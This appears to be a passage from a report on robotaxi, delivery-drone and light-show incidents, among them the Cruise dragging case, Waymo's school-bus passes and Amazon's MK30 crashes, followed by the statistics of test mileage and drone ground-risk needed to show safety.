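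Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours but did not give it to the DMV for another ten days. It also had to file written reports with NHTSA under the Standing General Order, which requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The one-day and ten-day reports both left out the dragging, which appeared only in the 30-day report. Anyone counting crashes from the first two reports would have recorded a collision caused by a hit-and-run driver and missed the dragging, which the taxi caused on its own.

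Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a fixation on correcting news stories that had left out the Nissan. It did not find that Cruise had intended to deceive anyone. Its lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. But they did not interview the regulators, and they were working for Cruise and General Motors, so the finding on intent deserves less weight than the timeline, which rests largely on messages written at the time.

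Cruise kept its fleet running after the crash. Its chief executive called it an "extremely rare event" and pointed to the company's overall safety record. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise then stopped driverless operations and recalled 950 vehicles. The chief executive resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24 percent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). By January 2024 the US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were also investigating.

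### A child outside a school in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a Waymo car dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and turned left onto 24th Street with nobody inside. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A 9-year-old girl got out of the last one, went round its front and hurried across the road behind a large SUV. The Waymo car was doing 17 mph. It braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

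This account comes from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which draws on video from a school security camera and the car's own cameras. As of September 2026, the NTSB had not determined a probable cause and had published only preliminary findings, which don't give the speed at impact. The usually quoted figure is Waymo's own. The company said the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her, according to KFI AM 640's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near School, NHTSA Launches Investigation* (2026).

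The car arguably did well. It was driving 8 mph under the limit and braked hard as soon as the girl came into view, and she walked away. William Riggs, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, told KQED that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit in school zones, unlike many human drivers, and that the injuries would have been much worse at a higher speed.

The opposing view is that 17 mph was too fast for that street at that hour. NHTSA opened an investigation within a week, and its description of the scene, reported by The Washington Times (2026), includes other children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars. All of them were visible before the girl was. The collision also happened about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone.

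At a steady rate of braking, the distance a car needs to slow down is proportional to the difference between the squares of its starting and final speeds. By Waymo's figures, its car slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph, a difference of 17² − 6², or 253. For a car stopping from 15 mph, the difference is only 15², or 225, so over the same distance it would have stopped just short of her. A car braking from the 25 mph limit would still have been doing about 19 mph when it hit her, even if it had reacted just as quickly.

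The braking probably spared the girl a much worse injury, but a car going 2 mph slower might not have touched her. The calculation relies on Waymo's speed figures and leaves out the girl's movement, so the exact speed at which the car would have missed her is uncertain. It still shows that keeping to the speed limit is a poor test of safe driving here. A better test is whether the software slows down when children are nearby and a row of stopped cars could be hiding another child.

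The car behaved much better after the impact than Cruise's taxi did. It stopped almost at once and stayed in its lane. A remote assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. But this was an easier case because the girl had walked clear of the car, so it does not show what the software would have done if she had been underneath.

### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

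Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be about to cross. On 22 September 2025, someone filmed a Waymo car in Atlanta passing a stopped bus that was letting children off, according to School Transportation News' *NHTSA Investigates Autonomous Waymo Rides After Illegal School Bus Passing*. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October.

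The school district in Austin later documented 19 illegal passes, and Atlanta's public schools recorded six. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, as The Straits Times reported in *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

Waymo's engineers found a cause within weeks, which the company's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains. The cars already had a feature meant to keep them from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users intended to do, and most of the fleet was running it by mid-September. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the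 road.

The older feature produced this behaviour only after Waymo changed the predictions it used. An engineer testing the feature or the predictions alone might have found nothing wrong.

Waymo installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and on 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It reported 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. The Austin district had asked Waymo to stop operating near its schools, and the company refused, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*.

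In the filing, Waymo noted that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. That lowers the risk, but a child walking round the front of a bus may be out of sight until she steps into the next lane. In Santa Monica, the car's sensors were working and it braked hard, but it still hit a girl who came out from behind an SUV. A few dozen passes without a collision are weak evidence that the next pass will be harmless.

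Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in a statement that he was confident the company's cars were safer around school buses than human drivers (*Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps*, Claims Journal, 2026). He may be right, because human drivers often break the rule against passing stopped school buses. Testing the claim would require counting how many stopped buses the cars met and how many they passed, and doing the same for human drivers on the same streets.

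### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

On 12 January 2026, nearly two months after the fix, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. A Waymo car with nobody inside, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. Three ordinary cars drove past the bus in the lane beside it.

The Waymo car then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none hit anyone. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account based on video, gives no reason for the assistant's answer.

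The car was right to ask for help. The person who answered knew the scene only through what the car sent, and other traffic was not stopping for the bus. A wrong "No" could also do much more harm than a wrong "Yes". The assistant's "No" sent the car past children who were boarding, while a "Yes" about a bus with its signals off would only have made the car wait for no reason.

Waymo could therefore treat the two answers differently. It could require a second person to confirm a "No", or keep the car stopped while its cameras detect a stop arm. Both would cause some needless waiting. A second person looking at the same poor image might make the same mistake, so the second check would help most if it used different information.

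Remote staff failed in another way after the Cruise crash. Contractors in Arizona connected to the taxi within about 5 seconds of the impact, but the software had not waited for their advice, and the car was already pulling over with the woman underneath. One contractor later recalled seeing her thrown onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps.

Koopman found no sign that anyone working for Cruise called the emergency services. A bystander called them within two minutes. The remote team described the crash as a minor collision, and Cruise took two hours to raise it to the highest level of severity. Quinn Emanuel found no indication that, before a review weeks later, Cruise spoke to the contractors who had dealt with the car. In Santa Monica, by contrast, the remote assistant called for help before moving the car.

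As these cases show, remote staff may make decisions during driverless miles, so a driverless fleet's crash record measures the software together with the people who advise it. If a company hires less experienced assistants or gives each of them more cars to look after, the fleet's safety could change even if the software stays the same. School Bus Fleet reported that a US Senate investigation has raised concerns about how companies use these workers.

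### A repair that did not end the problem

Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after the fix. Two days after the wrong answer, another one passed a bus on a special-needs route in Austin. On 25 March 2026 a Waymo car passed an Austin school bus while children were boarding, and the NTSB added the case to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

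On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether an earlier recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, the agency's investigators wrote that "a majority of incidents" had happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved how its cars behave around school buses and had received no citations since March.

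NHTSA has not published the number of incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Without that number, it is hard to interpret the statement that "a majority" came after the fix. The fault that Waymo described was on the road for only about two months before the company finished the repair, and the period after the repair was probably much longer. Schools had also begun watching for Waymo's cars. Passes could therefore have become much rarer after the fix, even if most of the known ones happened then. Waymo's count of citations leaves out passes that did not lead to a ticket, including the first one that Waymo linked to the fault.

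The later passes show that the fix did not end the behaviour, though it may still have worked as designed. Waymo had changed the software so that clearing the way for other vehicles no longer took priority over waiting for a school bus. On 12 January the car did wait, then left because of the assistant's answer, which the change was not meant to address. Other passes may have had other causes, such as a camera missing a stop arm. Replaying the original incidents, as Uber did after Tempe, would not reveal those causes.

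NHTSA's query is meant to find out what caused the later passes, and opening it is not a finding that the recall failed. The NTSB is separately investigating the same question. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the NTSB's final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation began in January 2026. To tell whether the fix helped, investigators would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars encountered before and after it, how many they passed, and why they passed each one.

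## Injuries from drones and ground robots

A drone can crash with nobody nearby because it can spend most of a flight over roofs, fields or water, whereas a driverless taxi passes pedestrians on almost every trip. Nobody was nearby in most of the well-documented drone crashes, including one in Melbourne in which more than 400 drones fell into a harbour. But in Orlando, Florida, a drone from a light show hit a child and badly injured him.

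Nobody steers these drones in normal flight, but some are more autonomous than others. A light-show drone follows a prewritten list of timed positions. A delivery drone such as Amazon's MK30 also scans for obstacles and can select a landing site in an emergency.

### Two light shows

On 21 December 2024, the company Sky Elements flew about 500 drones in a Christmas show at Lake Eola in Orlando. Each drone weighed 2.18 pounds. Software flew the drones while a pilot watched from a ground station.

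According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, a few drones did not accept their launch data, so the crew fixed the network and restarted the whole fleet. Every system then showed green except on two drones, which the crew removed. But nobody had sent the drones the file with their final flight paths, and the show's centre was slightly out of line. The drones rose in uneven layers and collided as they moved into their first picture. Many fell, and one flew towards the audience.

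A drone hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest and knocked him out. His parents said his injuries required open-heart surgery, Fox News (2025) reported.

A geofence, a boundary programmed into each drone, should have kept the drones away from the crowd. According to the company's logs, the whole show was rotated by 7 degrees, which put the fence too close to the audience. A 7-degree rotation moves a point 100 metres from the centre by about 12 metres. The fence setting was also 5 metres instead of the company's usual 1 metre. Together the errors left a smaller safety area than the company's standard required.

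The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published this account. Sky Elements has proposed allowing more time to set up, having a senior pilot confirm that the crew has completed every step, and training its pilots further. These measures all depend on people catching the mistake, so software that blocked any launch without the right flight-path file would be a stronger safeguard.

On 14 July 2023 an operator launched 500 drones from a wharf for a display over Victoria Harbour in Melbourne, and 427 of them ended up in the water, with no reported injuries. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), traces the failure to wind.

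The manufacturer's wind limit was 15.6 knots, and the crew measured winds of up to 14 knots at ground level. The pilot remarked that they had not tested for gusts at the height of the show, but they launched without testing for them. Over the harbour, the drones met winds of more than twice the limit.

Fifteen seconds after the first drones took off, 45 of them were out of position. The swarm still set off for the show area on schedule, and within 30 seconds more than half the drones were reporting errors. The pilot's first command to hold position failed because the pilot had not selected any drones to send it to. A second command got through five seconds later, but by then drones were colliding. They had no sensors for avoiding each other and relied on each drone being at its planned position at the planned time. The ground station soon lost contact with almost 400 of the drones.

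The control software displayed the wind speed in a corner of the screen throughout. A recent update had added this display, and the pilot didn't know it existed. It gave no alarm when the wind passed the limit. The pilot told investigators they would probably have stopped the show if they had noticed it.

The Melbourne drones were programmed to turn back if they crossed their geofence, and to shut off their motors if they stayed outside it. A drone falls when its motors shut off, so this is an acceptable emergency response only if the area below is clear. Patrol boats kept other vessels out of an exclusion zone, which planners had sized from the drones' height and top speed. In Orlando, a single drone out of 500 reached the crowd and seriously injured someone.

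### Amazon's MK30

The MK30 is far heavier, with a maximum weight of 82 pounds. It cruises at up to 73 mph and drops parcels of up to 5 pounds from about 13 feet, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. Amazon says the drones "independently see and make real-time decisions while in flight" to avoid obstacles, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon delivery drone dumps Texas woman's parcel straight into her swimming pool*. The MK30's known crashes have not seriously injured anyone, but several reveal weaknesses in those decisions.

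On 16 December 2024, two Amazon MK30 drones crashed four minutes apart at a test range in Pendleton, Oregon. Each cut power to its six propellers in mid-air, one at 217 feet and the other at 183. False lidar readings had caused the software to register a landing, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which carries Bloomberg's reporting on NTSB documents. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the NTSB's record of one crash, gives the probable cause as a wrong altitude indication from a recent software update.

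Bloomberg reported that the update had made the lidar more prone to errors in rain. FLYING disputes that it was raining, because the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. Either way, both drones had the same software and had the same error within minutes of each other. The previous model had a backup landing sensor, which Amazon left off the MK30. A different kind of sensor might have shown that the lidar was wrong before the motors stopped.

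Two months later, Amazon tested how the MK30 handles problems during a delivery. Staff put a cart in the delivery area and flew a second drone above the MK30. The MK30 detected the other drone, descended to avoid it and hit the cart. It came to rest on the ground, then unexpectedly took off again, began to oscillate and crashed. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) attributes the accident to the MK30's failure to keep clear of an obstacle. The MK30 made the accident worse by moving again after a collision, as the Cruise taxi did in San Francisco.

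The next crashes happened in commercial service on 1 October 2025, when two MK30s flew into the same construction crane nine minutes apart in Tolleson, Arizona. NTSB Reports, an independent search site, carries the NTSB's factual text on both crashes in *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025) and *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025).

Amazon's ground crews scanned the area from rooftops each morning and around midday. They saw no obstacles during the morning scan, at about 6:58. Workers raised the crane between 7:30 and 8:00. The first drone hit it at 9:49, on a route planned at about 200 feet, and the drone's battery caught fire on the ground. The crane operator stopped work to look at the damage, and the second drone hit the stationary crane at 9:58. One person was checked for smoke inhalation, according to Gizmodo.

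A crane can go up in half an hour, so two scans a day are not enough by themselves. The drone's own obstacle avoidance should have kept it from hitting a crane put up between scans, and the NTSB does not explain in its text why it didn't. The second crash looks easier to prevent, because the second drone would probably not have reached the crane if losing the first had automatically stopped or diverted others on the same route.

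Delivery drones have also hit overhead cables. On 18 November 2025 an MK30 clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, while climbing away from a delivery, and then landed itself. On 20 November 2026 another caught a fibre-optic cable as it rose from a back garden in Huntington Woods, near Detroit. It lost a propeller, wobbled out of control and came down on a neighbour's garage, according to Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage*. Nobody was hurt. The customer's husband said he had realised that the drone was under a wire and would hit it on the way up.

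The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, is investigating the Michigan crash. Mint reported that the NTSB had not yet decided whether to investigate, but Aviation Week reported in *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* that both agencies were investigating. In February 2026, an MK30 drone also hit an apartment building in Richardson, Texas, causing minimal damage (Ryan, *Amazon Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building*). Amazon said it was looking for the cause.

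Drones can avoid wires near houses by staying higher. Drones from Wing, Waymo's sister company at Alphabet, hover about 23 feet up and lower the parcel on a tether, according to Yanko Design's *Wing’s Walmart drones are coming to Denver and Seattle* (2026). But a Wing drone crashed and caught fire in Kemah, Texas, on 1 March 2026, and a power line is the suspected cause.

### Robots on the ground

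There is less evidence about injuries from ground robots than from drones. In July 2016, an autonomous Knightscope K5 security robot weighing about 300 pounds knocked down a 16-month-old boy at a shopping centre in Palo Alto, California, and ran over his foot, according to his parents. He had minor injuries. Knightscope said the robot had swerved to avoid the boy, who then ran into it, and that its robots had covered about 25,000 miles with no previously reported incident. Without an independent investigation or public sensor logs, it is hard to know which account is right.

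Deaths involving robots at work are better documented. *Robot-Related Fatalities at Work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) counted 41 deaths, most of them involving stationary robots. Stationary robots usually repeat programmed movements, so these deaths are weak evidence about robots that find their own way around a warehouse.

Sidewalk delivery robots are slower and lighter than cars, which should limit the harm they do. But their operators don't publish a complete count of injuries alongside miles travelled, so outsiders can't calculate an injury rate.

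### Miles without a known serious injury

Cruise's taxis injured someone only after millions of miles, but the evidence doesn't show the same pattern for drones. The boy in Orlando was hit by a show drone, a type that flies for minutes at a time over a small area. There are no well-documented serious injuries from the drones of the companies that have flown the most miles.

Zipline, which began by delivering blood to hospitals in Rwanda, claims its drones have flown more than 100 million miles autonomously without a serious injury. Zipline and Wing together have made more than two million deliveries, according to FLYING. Amazon told reporters that its drones make nearly 6,000 flights a day and have delivered hundreds of thousands of packages in 2026.

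These are the companies' own figures, and no outside auditor appears to have checked them. A claim of no serious injuries is easier to trust than a claim of few crashes, because a serious injury would probably attract attention, at least in an American suburb. Minor crashes can get little scrutiny. The NTSB, for example, classed the Waco cable strike as a "non-action event" and did not investigate. Amazon calls incidents "extremely rare" but has not published a full count of them to go with its number of flights.

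### Calculating the risk to people below

Engineers estimate the danger to people on the ground by multiplying four numbers:

Deaths per flight hour = failures per flight hour × people per square metre × area struck × chance that a strike kills

Suppose a drone crashes once every 10,000 hours, a failure rate of 0.0001 per hour. It flies over a suburb with 1,000 people per square kilometre, or 0.001 per square metre. A crash sweeps across 5 square metres of ground, and anyone hit has a 30 percent chance of dying. These values are illustrative.

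Multiplying the density by the area gives 0.005, so one crash in 200 hits somebody. With a 30 percent chance of death, about one crash in 670 kills. Including the failure rate gives:

0.0001 × 0.001 × 5 × 0.3 = 0.00000015 deaths per flight hour

That is 0.15 deaths per million flight hours. If Amazon's 6,000 daily flights lasted ten minutes each, the fleet would fly 1,000 hours a day. At this rate, it would kill someone about once every 18 years.

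The table changes one or two of these numbers at a time and keeps the same failure rate throughout.

| Situation | People per m² | Area struck (m²) | Chance of death if hit | Deaths per million flight hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suburb | 0.001 | 5 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Farmland | 0.00002 | 5 | 0.3 | 0.003 |
| Suburb, with a parachute | 0.001 | 5 | 0.03 | 0.015 |
| Suburb, with a lighter drone | 0.001 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
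| Dense crowd | 1 | 5 | 0.3 | 150 |

The choice of route affects the danger most here. The same drone is 50,000 times more dangerous over the crowd than over the farmland, although it is no more likely to crash.

A parachute makes a falling drone less likely to kill someone it hits. Ignoring air resistance, a drone that drops from 200 feet hits the ground at about 77 mph. Slowing it to 12 mph removes more than 97 percent of its kinetic energy. But a parachute needs height to open, so it would probably have been useless when the MK30 hit a cable just above a garden. It also lets the wind carry the drone sideways, perhaps towards people. And if the drone's software wrongly registers a landing, as in Pendleton, a parachute controlled by the same software may not open.

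Making a drone lighter reduces the energy of an impact without relying on a parachute to open. An MK30 at its maximum weight has nearly six times the energy of Wing's 14-pound drone when both fall from the same height. According to Yanko Design, Zipline's 55-pound drone carries a parachute, whereas Wing relies on its drones being small and light. But the drone that badly injured the boy in Orlando weighed little more than two pounds, so low weight does not rule out serious injury.

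The formula can mislead when its numbers are averages. Many people in a suburb are indoors, where a roof may protect them, so the true risk may be lower than the population density suggests. But a delivery drone flies to people's homes, and customers come outside to watch. In Huntington Woods, the customer was filming when the drone hit the cable. A calculation that spreads crashes evenly along the route would leave out this added risk at the delivery point.

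A single cause can also make many drones fail at once. The Melbourne show should have involved about 83 hours of flying, or 500 drones for ten minutes each. At one failure per 10,000 hours, the expected number of crashes was less than 0.01, but over 400 drones crashed because they all met the same wind. A failure rate measured on calm evenings would not have predicted this.

The same arithmetic applies to Zipline's claim. At 60 mph, 100 million miles is about 1.7 million flight hours. The illustrative suburban drone would be expected to cause about 0.25 deaths in that time, so it too would most likely have killed no one. Much of Zipline's early flying was over rural Rwanda and Ghana, where the expected number would be lower still. Its record is good evidence that the service has been safe where it has flown, but weaker evidence of how often the drones fail or how safe they would be above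 a crowded city.

Cars are much less able to protect people by keeping away from them. A city taxi can avoid some streets and slow down near schools, but it has to drive close to people to do its job. More than 400 drones lost control in Melbourne, apparently without hurting anyone, but the same number of driverless cars losing control in a busy city would almost certainly hurt many people. A car's safety therefore depends much more on preventing failures and on stopping safely when one happens.

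### Approving flights beyond the pilot's sight

Many regulators use a version of this reasoning called the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, developed it for flights too risky for the simplest drone rules, including many in which the pilot can't see the drone. Its target is no more than one death on the ground per million flight hours. The suburban drone in the example would meet that target, but flying it over a dense crowd would produce an expected death rate 150 times the target.

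SORA starts by assigning a ground risk class, which depends on the drone's size and speed and on how many people live below. Size and speed are used to estimate the area struck and the chance of death. In version 2.5, a drone up to 3 metres across, flying at up to 35 metres per second, is in class 3 over land with fewer than 5 people per square kilometre. The class rises by one with each tenfold increase in that population limit, reaching class 6 at up to 5,000 people per square kilometre. Over ground that the operator controls and keeps clear of bystanders, the same drone is in class 1.

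The operator can then lower the class by showing, for example, that few people will be outdoors or that a parachute will make an impact much less harmful. Lowering it by one class corresponds roughly to cutting the risk to a tenth. If the final class is above 7, the operation is outside SORA and generally needs full certification, as a passenger aircraft does.

SORA combines the ground risk class, which doesn't measure how often the drone fails, with the risk of hitting other aircraft to set how much assurance the operator must provide about the drone's design, its maintenance and its crew's training. For low-risk flights, the operator's own declaration is often enough. Riskier flights need supporting evidence, and the riskiest also need checks by an independent party. Showing directly, with 95 percent confidence, that a drone fails no more than once in 10,000 hours would take about 30,000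 flight hours without a failure, so operators also rely on analysing what could go wrong.

In the United States, drone companies still depend largely on case-by-case permission from the FAA. The Orlando show had an FAA waiver, and Amazon was flying under an FAA exemption when its drones hit the crane. The FAA has proposed a general rule, Part 108, for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight. The proposal went to the White House for review on 10 July 2026, and in late November companies were still expanding ahead of the rule. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, had urged the FAA to slow down. It argued that two drones hitting the same crane within minutes pointed to a "systemic problem".

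The choice of target matters because the planned fleets are large. Amazon aims to deliver 500 million packages a year by drone by 2030. At ten minutes a flight, that would be about 83 million flight hours a year. Over that many hours, a fleet of the illustrative suburban drones would kill about 12 people, and a fleet that only just met SORA's target would kill about 83. A fair comparison would also count the deaths avoided by taking delivery vans off the road.

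## How many test miles would demonstrate safety

A company would have to drive its driverless cars a long way to show, by counting deaths, that they kill fewer people than human drivers do. American drivers had only 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet that was no safer could still go a long time without a death. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive before its record could show whether it was safer than human drivers.

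### Driving without a death

Suppose every mile carries the same small chance F of a death, and what happens in one mile does not affect the next. The chance of driving one mile without a death is then 1 − F, and the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. When F is tiny, this is almost exactly e^(−Fn).

For a car exactly as dangerous as the average human driver, F is 0.0000000109. Such a car has a 34 percent chance of driving 100 million miles without killing anyone, so a clean record over that distance is weak evidence that it is any safer. Over a longer distance, a clean record is harder to get by luck. To reach a confidence level C, the fleet has to drive far enough that a car with death rate F would have only a 1 − C chance of a clean record:

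e^(−Fn) = 1 − C, so n = −ln(1 − C) / F

For 95 percent confidence, the fleet has to drive 275 million miles (−ln(0.05), or about 3, divided by 0.0000000109), which is about three times the average distance between deaths in human driving. For 99 percent confidence, it has to drive 422 million miles. For 50 percent, a level that Kalra and Paddock say carmakers sometimes use for components, it has to drive 64 million.

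At a 95 percent confidence level, if many fleets exactly as dangerous as human drivers took the test, about 1 in 20 would pass by luck. The chance that a fleet that passes is safer than human drivers also depends on how likely that was before the test, so it is not necessarily 95 percent.

Many fleets that are safer than human drivers would also fail this test. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers has only a 22 percent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and one ten times as safe has a 74 percent chance. If the test allows one death, the fleet has to drive 435 million miles to support the same claim.

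### Measuring the death rate and comparing it with people's

A record without deaths only puts a ceiling on the death rate. To estimate the rate itself, a company has to wait for people to die. The number of deaths varies by chance, typically by about its own square root, so a larger count gives a more precise rate. For 95 percent confidence, the miles needed are:

n = (1.96 / δ)² / F

Here δ is the desired precision. An estimate within 20 percent of the true rate requires (1.96 / 0.2)², or about 96, deaths. At the human death rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles.

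Showing that a fleet is safer than people takes further still if the improvement is modest. Suppose its true death rate, Fₐ, is 20 percent below the human rate, Fₕ. The fleet might have bad luck and look no better than people, so the test also needs statistical power, which is the chance of detecting an improvement that really exists. Kalra and Paddock use this formula:

n = Fₐ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (Fₕ − Fₐ))²

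With 1.645 for 95 percent confidence and 0.842 for 80 percent power, the requirement is 11.3 billion miles. Leaving out the 0.842 cuts the requirement to 5 billion miles, but then half of all fleets that really are 20 percent safer would fail the test.

A large improvement is much easier to detect than a small one. Over a billion miles, we would expect about 11 deaths with human drivers, about 9 with a fleet that is 20 percent safer, and about 2 with a fleet that is 80 percent safer. Chance often moves a count of about 11 by 3 in either direction, so a fleet of average human drivers could easily have 9 deaths, but it would almost never have as few as 2.

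In the formula, the required distance is proportional to (1 − A) / A², where A is the improvement. For a 5 percent improvement, the distance is 215 billion miles. The formula is unreliable for large improvements, because it implies only a few deaths over the required distance. An exact calculation gives about 1.8 billion miles for a 50 percent improvement and about 580 million for an 80 percent one.

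### What a larger fleet changes

Kalra and Paddock imagined 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph. This was generous at the time, when Google had 55 self-driving cars that had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode in six years. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would cover those 1.3 million miles in little more than two days. The table compares the waiting times for 95 percent confidence, assuming that human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

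| What the fleet has to show | Event counted | Miles needed | 100 cars driving nonstop | 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than people's, with no events | Deaths | 275 million | 12.5 years | 69 weeks |
| | Injuries | 3.9 million | 2 months | 1 week |
| Its own rate to within 20% | Deaths | 8.8 billion | 400 years | 42 years |
| | Injuries | 125 million | 5.7 years | 31 weeks |
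| A 20% improvement, with 80% power | Deaths | 11.3 billion | 518 years | 54 years |
| | Injuries | 161 million | 7.3 years | 40 weeks |

The larger fleet gives less reason for pessimism than there was in 2016. It can drive enough miles within a year to measure the injury rate precisely, and in 16 months it can drive the 275 million miles needed for the simplest claim about deaths. Waymo had driven almost that far without a driver by June 2026, at 271.3 million miles, but the claim also requires that nobody died. Measuring the death rate precisely, or detecting a modest improvement in it, would still take decades.

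The larger fleet also does not help a company prove its cars are safe before putting them on public roads, the problem Kalra and Paddock set out to examine. If the cars are only as safe as human drivers, about three people will die during the 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that some uncertainty would remain whatever the method. They recommended pilot programmes in which companies, insurers, government and consumers share the liability, with rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in.

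They also warned that their mileage figures were minimums, because they treated the human death rate as known and fixed. The rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars became safer. It also includes motorcyclists, who die at about 20 times the overall rate. Leaving them out would lower the human rate, so a fleet would need more miles to show that it matched human drivers.

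### The older argument about critical software

Aircraft engineers had faced this problem decades earlier. Regulators wanted some critical systems to fail catastrophically less than once per billion hours, and in 1993 two papers examined whether testing could ever show that software was that reliable.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. On average, one copy would run for more than 1.1 million years before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought cost would rarely allow more than ten.

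They also considered whether engineers could fix each fault as it appeared and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs after its first repair and on fewer than 0.1 percent after its sixth. By extrapolation, it would meet the flight requirement after 23 repairs. But finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years, because the worst faults tend to appear first and each remaining one is harder to find.

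Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). They calculated that if someone starts with no opinion about a program and then sees it run for t hours without a failure, they should give it a 50 percent chance of running another t hours without one. By the same calculation, a fleet of cars that had driven 275 million miles without a death would have a 50 percent chance of a death in the next 275 million.

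They also explained why a shortcut that engineers use elsewhere does not work for software. A bridge that holds twice its normal load will almost certainly hold the normal one. But software can handle a heavy load and then fail on a light one, because its failures come from particular combinations of inputs, so there may be no equivalent test for software.

Testing can demonstrate safety more easily for cars than for aircraft because the human standard is much lower. At 25 mph, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about one death per 3.7 million hours, roughly 270 times the rate allowed for the aircraft systems. A large taxi fleet can also test thousands of copies of a driving system at once while passengers pay for the rides. The 1993 argument applies more strongly to bolder claims. To show that its cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would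 need about 132 years without a death.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on their earlier paper and denied ever setting one numerical limit for all software. How much testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing someone will pay for. Faster computers had made it possible to run far more tests in simulation, but people then had to trust the simulation. They thought society could accept a less demanding requirement early in a system's life, as long as it treated this as a decision about acceptable risk and did not claim that the tests had proved more than they had.

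### Combining miles with other evidence

The calculations so far ignore what is known about a car before its test drives, so a car with a well-tested backup that can always bring it to a stop needs as many miles as a car without one. This seems wasteful, and Bayesian statistics can make use of that knowledge. An assessor first uses it to estimate how likely the car is to be safe, then updates that probability as the car drives more test miles.

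The starting probabilities can contain hidden optimism. Someone may be able to justify being 90 percent sure that a car meets its design target, but hardly anyone can justify a probability for every possible death rate. If they use a convenient curve to fill in the other probabilities, the choice of curve may determine the answer.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses a method called conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, and the method fills in the rest with the assumptions that give the least favourable result.

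In one example, an assessor is 90 percent confident that a car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers and wants to be 95 percent confident that it is at least as safe as they are. The remaining 10 percent of the assessor's probability could cover anything from a slightly dangerous car to a terrible one. A terrible car would soon kill someone, so a record without deaths would quickly rule it out. A car only just worse than a human driver is the hardest to rule out, so the method assigns the whole 10 percent to that case.

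The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the car is good, and must reach 19 to 1. Over 69 million miles, the good car has a 99 percent chance of killing nobody and the bad one has a 47 percent chance. If nobody dies, the odds rise by a factor of 99/47, or about 2.1, to 19 to 1. So the car needs only 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million.

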